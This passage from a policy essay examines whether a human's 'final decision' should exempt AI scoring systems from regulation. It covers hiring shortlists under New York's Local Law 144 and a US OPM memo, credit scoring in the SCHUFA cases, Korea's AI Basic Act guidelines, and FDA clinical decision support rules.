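But the human decision isn't needed to exclude them. The ministry's test at the briefing also required a system to do seriously risky work, which already rules out the typing checker and the room-booking tool. The human decision can therefore remove only systems that do serious work, such as ranking applicants or scoring borrowers. The EU's exemption for narrow tasks and the seriousness requirement in Korea's statute handle trivial tools better because they depend on what the software does. The reply is a good argument against regulating by field alone, but it doesn't justify excluding systems because a human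 makes the final decision.

Another reply is that other laws still apply. This reply is strongest when the officer approves recommendations within seconds, because applicants would keep their rights under the Korean privacy regulator's draft standard. It fails when an officer checks each recommendation but gives it more weight than anything else. Privacy law would probably treat that as a human decision, and the briefing puts the software outside the AI Basic Act, so neither law would cover an influential score. Discrimination law would still apply, but applicants who don't know that software scored their applications will have trouble suspecting that it was biased.

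Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who spoke at the November seminar, argued that applicants need to know about the AI before they can object or seek redress. Kang warned that the Act's notice duty may already miss some of them if banks that built their own AI don't count as operators. Jeong added that the Act has too little on compensation and how it should connect with existing liability rules and insurance. In the January 2026 interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, Jang Yeo-kyung, director of a Korean research institute on digital rights, called the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI on people the Act's main flaw and asked for rights for the people affected. Given these gaps, other laws are a weak reason for removing the Act's protections.

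The best reply is that a graded criterion, like the one in the ministry's written guideline, rewards real review. It doesn't treat seven careful officers and one quick approver alike, and employers know how to earn the reward. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several measures: having reviewers record an independent judgement before they see the recommendation, showing them a range instead of a single score, asking for reasons whether they agree or disagree, keeping workloads manageable, and auditing a sample of agreements. The UK regulator's audit toolkit, the ICO's *Human review*, also calls for independent reviewers, which the criteria in the ICO's draft guidance don't mention.

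Even under a graded criterion, a classification can become wrong, because the quality of review can change after a vendor has classified its software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. A classification based on how much they relied on the tool in its first months would soon have been out of date. If good review removes a system from the high-impact category altogether, the operator may also stop keeping the records that would show when the review got worse.

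The reply succeeds if good review reduces the duties without ending them. Canada's four levels show that a law can adjust its requirements for a system and still cover it. Korea could keep notice and record-keeping for every system with a serious effect, and reduce the heavier duties for operators only for as long as they produce evidence of effective review.

Green would also put the burden of proof on the organization using the algorithm. A government agency would have to justify that use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval beforehand. Requiring public approval of every private lender's credit model would be slow and expensive, and the fourth premise is a fair objection to that. Asking the lender for the evidence would cost much less. A bank whose officers recorded their own decisions before seeing the software's score could then qualify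 for lighter duties, and its applicants would still learn that software had scored them.

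## Hiring: when the shortlist decides before the person does

A loan officer who accepts recommendations within seconds still has every application on the screen. In hiring, software can remove most applicants before anyone opens their files, even if a person chooses everyone who gets a job. Whether a human made the final decision then depends on whether one examines the choice of whom to hire or the earlier removal of applicants.

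### One thousand applicants for five jobs

Suppose a company advertises five jobs and receives 1,000 applications. Software scores and ranks them all. A recruiter reads the top 50 and sends 15 to a manager, who interviews those applicants and hires five. At three minutes per application, the recruiter spends two and a half hours reading. Reading all 1,000 would take 50 hours, which is why the company bought the software.

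The company can truthfully say that a person makes every hire, but nobody read 950 of the 995 unsuccessful applications.

| Decision | People | Who read the application | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 5 | The recruiter and the manager | The manager's choice |
| Place on the shortlist | 50 | The recruiter, but only afterwards | The software's ranking |
| Rejection from the shortlist | 45 | The recruiter and, for ten of them, the manager | A person's judgement |
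| Rejection before the shortlist | 950 | Nobody | The software's ranking |

The software chose which 950 applicants to reject. The company might reply that a human decided about them as well, because the recruiter chose to read only 50 files, but that choice only set the number. The exception for simple rules in the UK privacy regulator's draft guidance probably wouldn't help the company, because the software evaluates each applicant, so the 950 rejections would be solely automated even though the five hires would not.

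The company could also point out that the recruiter was free to open any of the 950 files. If that is true, and the rejections go out only later, Baum and Laux's test would put the recruiter on the loop for those applicants, as someone who could have stopped the result. This is a weak safeguard, because a recruiter with 50 promising files for five jobs has little reason to look further and no way of knowing which of the other 950 the software misjudged.

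Mistakes below the cut-off are also hard to discover. If the recruiter overrates someone on the shortlist, the manager may notice at the interview, but if the software ranks an excellent applicant 600th, the company never learns how that person would have done. Even if all five new employees turn out well, that is poor evidence that the ranking treated the other applicants properly.

Careful review of the shortlist can't repair this. Suppose 600 men and 400 women applied, and the top 50 consists of 35 men and 15 women. An unbiased recruiter choosing among equally good candidates would on average select seven men for every three women, compared with six for every four among the applicants. Even a perfect reviewer of the shortlist couldn't help the other 950 applicants. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals chose between two applicants in front of them, so its results bear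 on how a recruiter might treat the 50 on the shortlist.

### Typing errors, calendars and interview scores

Companies also use AI for many other hiring tasks. One way to compare these tools is by whether a software mistake could keep someone from getting the job without anyone noticing.

Lee Geun-woo, a Korean lawyer, contrasts a typo checker with a ranking tool by asking whether each sways the hiring decision. A checker that corrects CVs before the recruiter reads them ordinarily doesn't, because if it misses an error, the recruiter just sees a misspelt word. It would sway the decision if it counted the errors and the company rejected everyone with more than five. The software would hardly have changed, but it would now be screening people, and would probably be hardest on those who applied in a second language.

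A scheduling tool usually matters just as little. It offers interview times to the 15 people the recruiter has already picked, and if it double-books somebody, the company apologises and finds another time. But some employers might set it to close the application of anyone who doesn't answer within a day. It would then be rejecting people, even if the vendor calls it a scheduling tool.

Interview-scoring tools are harder to classify. Suppose all 50 people on the shortlist record answers to set questions, and software scores the recordings. If the manager watches all 50 before seeing the scores, the scores are a second opinion. If the manager watches only the ten with the highest scores, the tool has produced another shortlist, and 40 people are rejected without anyone watching their interviews. Those 40 are still better off than the 950 applicants who missed the first shortlist, because the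 recruiter did read their applications.

### The hiring example in the Korean guideline

If "final judgement" in the January briefing in Seoul means the decision to hire, the ranking tool in the example falls outside the high-impact category. But the Ministry of Science and ICT also included a worked hiring example in its guideline on operators' duties, and that example suggests the opposite.

It is a sample of the safety document that an operator must keep. In the sample, a fictional firm sells AI-Career, a system that reviews CVs and cover letters, conducts video interviews and decides by itself who passes. The glossary defines a final decision as deciding whether to hire someone *or whether they pass a stage*. By that definition, the ranking software makes 950 final decisions, so the company can no longer say that a person makes them all.

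The glossary entry appears in a specimen within a non-binding guideline, so it doesn't settle what the ministry meant at the briefing. But it is the better definition for an applicant, because someone who fails the first stage has no later decision to wait for. Rhim also thinks the statute may cover CV screening and candidate ranking, in a note for multinational employers titled *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*.

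The specimen is less reassuring about supervision. It gives three situations that call for intervention:

- The system's confidence in a result is too low, for instance 0.62 when the threshold is 0.80. The system then shows a low-confidence notice with the result.
- The system can't find sentences in the applicant's answers to support its assessment. The operator then gets an error message.
- The gap between groups, such as men and women, in the share recommended for hiring exceeds a set limit. Staff then re-examine all the results for the affected group.

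Only the last of these clearly makes a person go back over the results. If the system is confident but wrong in rejecting an applicant, a person reviews the decision only if the applicant objects or the mistake is part of a wider pattern.

The imaginary vendor's user guide also forbids customers from rejecting anyone solely on the AI result. This is hard to reconcile with a product that decides by itself who passes. An employer that followed this rule would need another ground for each of the 950 rejections, so someone would have to look at the files.

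### The US personnel office's memo

The US federal government has dealt with ranking more directly. On 27 August 2026, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sent agencies a memo urging them to use more AI in hiring, partly to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. OPM explains how it would apply the "principal basis" test from White House memorandum M-25-21. The advice isn't binding, and each agency remains responsible for its own classifications.

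Kupor lists four groups of uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting material such as job announcements and interview questions, helping an official evaluate applicants, checking a file for gaps before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring in aggregate. Most of these come with conditions. For example, if a check before an offer raises a flag that could remove a candidate, someone must verify it against the source documents.

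Software that drafts job criteria can help exclude applicants even if it never evaluates them. For example, if it writes "five years' experience" into the minimum qualifications, it helps exclude applicants with four years. OPM therefore wants agencies to validate AI-drafted criteria against the duties of the job before using them, and to treat the use as high-impact if they don't.

OPM presumes that software is high-impact if it rates, ranks or scores candidates. To rebut the presumption, an agency must have an authorised official review the whole record and justify the result from it, such that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents. Each score must also be traceable to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own responses. If nobody can trace the scores, they are probably a principal basis for the decision "whether or not a human official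 certifies the result".

OPM also treats review as nominal when an official's written reason for rejecting an applicant merely restates the AI's reason, without a check against the application. The agency should then classify that use of AI as high-impact. An auditor could apply this standard by comparing the two reasons.

An agency that hired like the company in the example would have trouble meeting these conditions. Officials would have read the files of the people they hired, but no official would have made the independent judgement needed for the justification in the case of the 950. Reading those files too would take another 47.5 hours and use up the time the software had saved.

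OPM lets the official review how a score came about "in summary form", and for CV screening it expects agencies to establish accuracy through sampling. An agency might conclude that an official can certify the whole ranking after checking the scoring plan and a few dozen files. The requirement to review the entire record makes this reading seem the weaker one, but an agency under pressure to hire within 80 days has an obvious reason to prefer it, since checking a sample is faster.

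The memo accounts for the possibility that reviewers become less careful over time. Under OPM's model wording, agencies commit to revisiting a classification if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as documented.

### New York City's law on screening

New York City regulates screening instead. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines an "employment decision" as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. In one example from the rules, an employer that uses a tool to screen CVs and schedule interviews needs an audit even though the tool doesn't make the final hiring decision.

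An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

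The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the example, the software shortlisted 35 of 600 men (5.8%) and 15 of 400 women (3.75%), so the ratio for women is about 0.64. US employment law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. The city sets no minimum, so the company could publish the 0.64 ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Still, the calculation covers all 1,000 applicants, including the 950 whom a review of the shortlist would miss.

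The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rules, this means one of three things:

- The employer relies solely on the output and considers no other factor.
- The output is one of several criteria and counts for more than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

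The company in the example meets the first condition because rank alone eliminated the 950, but a small change might put it outside the law. Suppose it combines the AI score with years of experience and a test result, weights the three equally, and has the recruiter read the top 50 as before. The AI score then counts for no more than any other criterion. If the company weighted the AI score at 40% and the others at 30% each, the law would apply again.

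Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, either. If most applicants have similar experience and test results but very different AI scores, the AI score will largely determine who makes the top 50. The rule depends on the score's weight in the formula, which an employer can set as it likes, but the score's effect on the ranking may be much larger than that weight suggests.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

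*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check on the law, made a few months after it took effect. In it, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers they checked, but this doesn't show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have posted its audit where the students couldn't find it, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. The sample also consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell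 University students, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant work.

Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 answered. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

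Several others posted statements saying they didn't rely solely on automated tools. This is the same defence as "a person makes the final decision", and it is insufficient under the city's rules, which can cover a tool even when it isn't the only factor. But nobody outside the company can check how much weight the score had. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers with identical software can have different legal duties because they describe their internal processes differently, and the law offers no formal way to challenge those descriptions.

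The employer therefore decides whether its recruiters exercise enough discretion, and that decision determines whether anyone else sees the evidence. It has a reason to decide that they do, because a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and such a case could cost much more than the city's fines.

The published figures fit this explanation, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, some auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Fair tools could also explain the figures, but auditors in the same interviews thought many tools on the market fall below 0.8.

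More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 that they knew to be public between July 2023 and early November 2024, and report that even finding and archiving them was difficult. The share of covered employers that publish audits still can't be calculated, because the number of covered employers is unknown.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations.

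Timko and Schmidt also report, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. All 17 potential violations therefore concern companies that had accepted, at least in practice, that the law might apply to them. The review couldn't test the many employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them.

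Complaints are unlikely to fill the gap, because an applicant in 600th place gets the same rejection letter as one whose file the recruiter read and, without a notice, has no reason to suspect that software was involved. *Null Compliance* describes DCWP as having no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's later audit found that the department has this power but rarely uses it. The audit is more reliable on this point because the auditors examined the department's procedures and interviewed its staff.

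DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which could show whether a recruiter ever looks past the top 50. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

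That may change under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Illinois may leave employers less room to decide for themselves whether its rules cover them. Its ban on discriminatory AI in employment and a duty to give notice took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates a covered employment decision, for example by screening CVs. If Illinois adopts the rules as drafted, an employer couldn't avoid giving notice by cutting the AI score's weight from 40% of the total to a third. A tool that only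 books interviews for people the recruiter has already chosen would probably still be exempt, because the draft excludes standard software whose output doesn't influence employment decisions.

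## Lending: when a score from elsewhere settles the case

An employer that ranks applicants runs the ranking itself, but a lender often gets its most important score from a credit agency, a separate company that grants no loans. The agency can say that the lender makes the decision, and the loan officer usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

### From an application to an interest rate

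A lender collects data, such as the applicant's income, debts and payment record, and software then turns the data into a score. South Korea's credit bureaus estimate the chance that a person will fall badly behind on payments, for instance by 90 days or more, within a year, according to Jang Hyo-seon's *인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구*. At NICE, one of the bureaus, repayment history makes up 28.4% of the assessment, the type of credit used 27.5% and the level of debt 24.5%. Lenders also build their own scoring systems to approve loans and set limits and interest rates.

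The lender then sets the cut-off and the price. Suppose it earns €400 on a €5,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses €3,000 on average if the borrower defaults. With a repayment probability of *p*, the expected profit is 400*p* − 3,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above about 88%. An applicant with an 86% chance of repaying would cost the lender about €76 on average, so the lender refuses, although most such applicants would have repaid. If the lender charged enough interest to earn €600, the break-even point would fall to about 83%, and the same applicant would get the loan at the higher rate.

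Staff have the most room to change a result at the end, when a loan officer may be able to make an exception. They can also correct wrong data at the start, but they can't change the score, and managers have usually set the cut-off and the price scale in advance. To make an exception, an officer needs a reason that the score doesn't already reflect, such as the applicant's new job.

Reviewing refusals alone would miss much of a score's effect. In 2008 Shinhan Bank in South Korea introduced a model that gave applicants 13 points if they had finished only secondary school and 54 if they had a postgraduate degree. Jang Hyo-seon recounts that state auditors later found the bank had refused 44,368 people between 2008 and 2011, 14,138 of them because of their education. Another 73,796 got their loans but paid more interest for the same reason. The model predates the use of AI in Korean credit scoring,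 but an AI model can affect interest rates in the same way.

Applicants have had little success in challenging the score itself. NICE received 82 objections from 2020 to 2022 and accepted none. But 48 of them asked how NICE had arrived at a score or how to raise one, and may not have alleged a mistake.

### The SCHUFA case

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she had no negative payment entries and had kept up with a mortgage. The score came from a scorecard made for this one loan product, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans. It was harsher than SCHUFA's standard score for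 banks.

She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The state of Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

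The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges worked through three conditions:

- There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic.
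- The decision has to have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The score was therefore itself a decision where it played "a determining role" in granting credit. Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless one of its exceptions applies.

The judges looked for automation at SCHUFA, where nobody reviewed the score, so even a careful review by a TeamBank officer wouldn't have made the calculation less automated. The officer could still matter under the third condition, because the score would no longer determine the outcome if a bank's officers regularly lent to people with poor scores and refused people with good ones. The ruling thus adds a test of the score's influence to a rule about solely automated decisions, and an officer's signature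 alone doesn't take the score outside that rule.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's act counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would count only as preparation, and the applicant couldn't demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind it. She couldn't get an explanation from the bank either, even if the bank's own decision was fully automated, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

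If a loan officer checks every recommendation against the whole file but gives the recommendation more weight than anything else, the bank's refusal is probably a human decision. But if an outside agency supplied the score, the applicant may have been subject to two decisions, the officer's and an earlier, fully automated one by the agency.

The judgment's weak point is its factual basis. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU took the claim about "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court and did not examine how banks use scores. Another court could accept the legal reasoning and still find that a particular bank had used the score as one factor among several.

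TeamBank made that argument when the case returned to Wiesbaden. It told the data protection commissioner that it requested the special score for every application, but also considered income and existing debts. In late 2025 the court still found that the bank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, PPC Land reports. A bank that commissions a scorecard for one product because the standard score predicts too poorly can hardly say that the scorecard has little effect on its decisions. The court ordered the commissioner to make SCHUFA explain the score, more than seven years after the bank had refused the loan.

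### What the explanation must contain

By then the CJEU had ruled on explanations in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, the person can demand that the company describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that they can understand which of their data it used and how.

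A company can't explain a score just by handing over the algorithm, because few people could understand it. The CJEU suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

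Two months later, a regional court in Bavaria applied this idea in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The court ordered SCHUFA to state, for each item of data used, what the score would have been without that item. Removing items one at a time can hide their effect. If someone has three missed payments on file and any one of them is enough to lower the score, removing one changes nothing, so each would seem harmless. The court therefore told SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and to report the score without the whole group.

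The Wiesbaden court instead required SCHUFA to rank the factors behind the score, starting with the most influential. SCHUFA also had to explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk, but could keep its formulas secret. General information about scoring was not enough, according to a summary of the ruling by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce.

Explanations like these can also help the bank officer. If an applicant learns that an old credit card lowered her score by four points, she can show the bank that she closed the account last year. The officer can then check this and has a reason to make an exception, whereas neither of them would know what to check from the score alone.

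### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

The CJEU left it to national courts to decide when a score plays a determining role, and German courts disagreed about the proof. The plaintiff in Bayreuth had applied to several banks for small consumer loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused. SCHUFA replied that it made no decisions and that its contracts forbade customers to process the score further by automated means, so on paper a person was involved in every refusal.

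Despite the contracts, the court presumed that banks which pay for SCHUFA's scores let them guide their decisions, and SCHUFA offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge reasoned that in mass-market lending, anyone reconsidering a refusal after a bad report would be highly unusual. For much larger loans, the judge thought banks more likely treated the score as one of several criteria. The court awarded the woman €3,000 in damages, though PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that SCHUFA intended to appeal.

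The judge's distinction is plausible given the cost of review. Half an hour of an officer's time costs little compared with the possible loss on a mortgage, but it could use up much of the profit on a €2,500 loan. People who borrow small amounts are therefore less likely to get real human review, whatever the contract between the agency and the bank requires.

Higher regional courts were stricter with plaintiffs. In June 2025 the Nuremberg court held, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), that the mere possibility that a score influenced a decision wasn't enough. PayTechLaw explains that these courts wanted specific proof for each refusal, partly because banking and consumer law requires lenders to also consider income and assets. That is a fair point about lenders' duties, but it doesn't show whether a particular lender fulfilled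 them.

In January 2026 the higher regional court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg) took a position close to the Korean briefing's. *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) limited claims against automated scoring to cases where the decision takes direct legal effect without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. A bank that formally decides would seem to be such a third party. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment, which depended on how strongly the bank relies on the score.

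Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, resolved much of the dispute on 21 October 2026. Four people had demanded to know how SCHUFA calculated their scores, and a higher court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose the weights. The federal judges overturned that order because the Dresden court hadn't checked whether the scores had been decisive for anyone's contract. Plaintiffs still bear the burden of proof, but they only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The court then presumes that the score was decisive.

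*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, compares the court's reasoning to lightning and thunder. If the refusal follows the score closely enough, the court assumes that the score caused it. Previously, the bank and SCHUFA had each pointed to the other, and the applicant couldn't see how either reached its result.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A bank may refuse someone with an excellent score because the person has just lost a job, and the timing would look the same. But the plaintiffs in these cases wanted an explanation, and a mistaken presumption requires little more of the agency than providing one. The agency will have difficulty rebutting the presumption because the bank holds the best evidence against it, such as an officer's notes on the applicant's income. Agencies may therefore start asking banks to document their reviews,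 which would help applicants more than a clause against automated processing.

The commentary's main criticism is that people get the deeper explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. A new provision in Germany's data protection act, which applies from 20 November 2026, should change that. It obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculation methods whether or not the score has had bad consequences, as Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports. Applicants would then no longer have to establish who really made the decision before learning how their score was calculated. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to a draft of the provision, mainly because it banned all use of address data, and doubted that the draft would bring legal certainty.

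SCHUFA has begun to replace the disputed score. The new score, in use since March 2026, uses 12 factors, down from more than 250 possible ones, each with published points. The company plans to retire the old score by the end of 2028.

### The Korean financial regulator's guideline

South Korea's Financial Services Commission, which regulates banks and insurers, differs from the science ministry on the human decision. On 18 June 2026, five months after the ministry's briefing, it presented a revised AI guideline with seven principles for all financial companies, in effect from 22 June. One principle treats AI as a "means of assistance" that needs human supervision (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies*, 2026). The daily Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) quotes the guideline as saying that high-risk AI systems should not carry out the final decision.

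The regulator describes the guideline as self-regulatory, so each company can adapt it to its size and the risk of its services. Under the guideline, lenders therefore have only a soft duty to give customers a human decision. Under the AI Basic Act, however, the same human decision ends the lender's extra obligations, according to the ministry.

| Korean rule | AI decides the loan alone | An officer makes the final decision |
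|---|---|---|
| Financial guideline, June 2026 | Goes against the guideline if the AI is high-risk | Follows the guideline on this point |
| AI Basic Act, as in the January 2026 briefing | Can be high-impact | Not high-impact |
| AI Basic Act, under the ministry's graded guideline | Probably high-impact | Depends on the officer's real contribution and the other factors |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. The Financial Services Commission reminds companies that high-impact AI must still meet the requirements of the AI Basic Act. But if a lender follows the guideline and has an officer decide every loan, none of its loan systems would be high-impact by the ministry's standard. In lending, the reminder would matter only to companies that had ignored the guideline. More likely, the regulator assumes that AI can be high-impact even when it only assists a human decision, which is also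 the more natural reading of the Act.

Kyunghyang Shinmun describes how one lender uses human review for loans to sole traders. The AI drafts a report that recommends a credit grade, a loan limit and an interest rate. A loan officer reviews the report and makes the final judgement, and the loan can't go through until the officer enters that judgement in the system. The lender could have automated the whole process, but it included a person to catch possible errors by the algorithm.

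The officer can stop any decision, because nothing happens without the officer's entry. But the draft already contains an answer to every question the officer has to decide, including the price. An officer who reads only the draft can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is right. Comparing it with the trader's accounts might reveal, for example, that a bad quarter was due to a shop renovation. If weak applications never reach the officer, the lender has the same problem as an employer that reads only its shortlist.

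In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, banking professionals followed a discriminatory model despite a warning. This gives some reason for caution, though an officer with a full set of accounts might do better. A lender could find out by having officers record a grade and a rate for some applications before they open the draft.

The guideline also requires employees and executives to make the final decisions and remain responsible for them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026). Including executives is sensible, because they choose the model and set the officer's caseload.

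Customers should also get reasons in ordinary language. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of 18 existing bank loans and a revolving balance at 63% of the credit limit. This is more useful than a score, though the applicant still doesn't learn how much either figure would have to fall for approval.

### A bank that provides AI to nobody

The AI Basic Act may not cover some lenders, even if their software makes every decision alone. Kim Dong-won reports that at the November 2026 seminar, the lawyer Kang Ji-won traced the problem to the word "provide" in the Act's definition of an operator. A bank that builds its own credit model could argue that it isn't an operator, because it provides customers with loans but uses the AI only internally, and no other firm provided the AI to the bank.

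Kang called such a reading out of touch with reality. A good reply to the bank's argument is that the legislature named loan assessments as an example of high-impact use and can hardly have meant to leave out the banks that make them. But this reply relies on the Act's purpose, while the bank's argument relies on the Act's wording. The bank is also the first to review its own status.

This gap could affect many borrowers, because Korean lenders commonly build their own scoring systems. It would also wrongly reward banks for building models rather than buying them. If a bank buys a model, the vendor is an operator and has to consider whether the product is high-impact, but if the bank builds an identical model, possibly nobody has to. A bank that uses its own model and has an officer sign each decision would have two separate arguments that the rules don't apply, either of which would be enough.

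European law is weaker here too. The CJEU was concerned about a gap because three parties were involved and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. A bank that uses its own model knows how the score is calculated, so that part of the reasoning doesn't apply. If its officers really review each case, its decisions are probably not solely automated, even if the officers usually follow the score. An applicant refused because of the bank's own score may therefore have less right to an explanation than one refused because of SCHUFA's.

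Kang wants the Korean government to clarify who counts as an operator and what operators must do, because asking only whether a company uses AI internally or supplies it to others leaves out the people the AI affects. A score affects a loan applicant in the same way whichever company's computer produced it.

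## Medicine: when the doctor could check the advice but may not

A loan officer usually can't check how a credit agency arrived at a score. In American medicine, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional could check how it arrived at a recommendation. But a doctor who could check a recommendation may still accept it without doing so.

### Four conditions for staying outside device law

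Congress created the exemption in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets it in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
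- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

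A program might read kidney results and current medicines from a patient's record and recommend a dose of a blood thinner. If it also shows the results, the guideline and the calculation, a doctor can follow the reasoning, and the program may be exempt from device law. If it shows only the dose, it fails the fourth condition, and its maker has to comply with that law, which can mean FDA review before sale.

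The fourth condition is more demanding than the South Korean briefing, because a doctor's signature isn't enough if the software doesn't show the basis for its advice. A maker can also design for it before any hospital buys the product, which avoids the timing problem of criteria that depend on the quality of review. But the condition requires only that review be possible, so the product is exempt even if the doctor just clicks "accept" without working through the calculation. Of the five elements of meaningful involvement, the condition mainly secures information. It can't secure time or freedom from pressure, which depend on the hospital.

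Human review also makes no difference under the first condition. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram is a device even if a radiologist examines the same image and every mark on it.

### The January 2026 revision

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. Critics of the old version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added limits with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA could change only how it interprets and enforces them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects them to let more products reach the market without FDA review.

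The change that matters most for human review concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA generally treated such software as a device, because it read the third condition as covering only lists of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. This is sensible in that a maker shouldn't have to pad a list with bad alternatives. But a doctor can accept a single answer without having to choose between options, so more now depends on the doctor actually reviewing it.

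### The same software in Europe and South Korea

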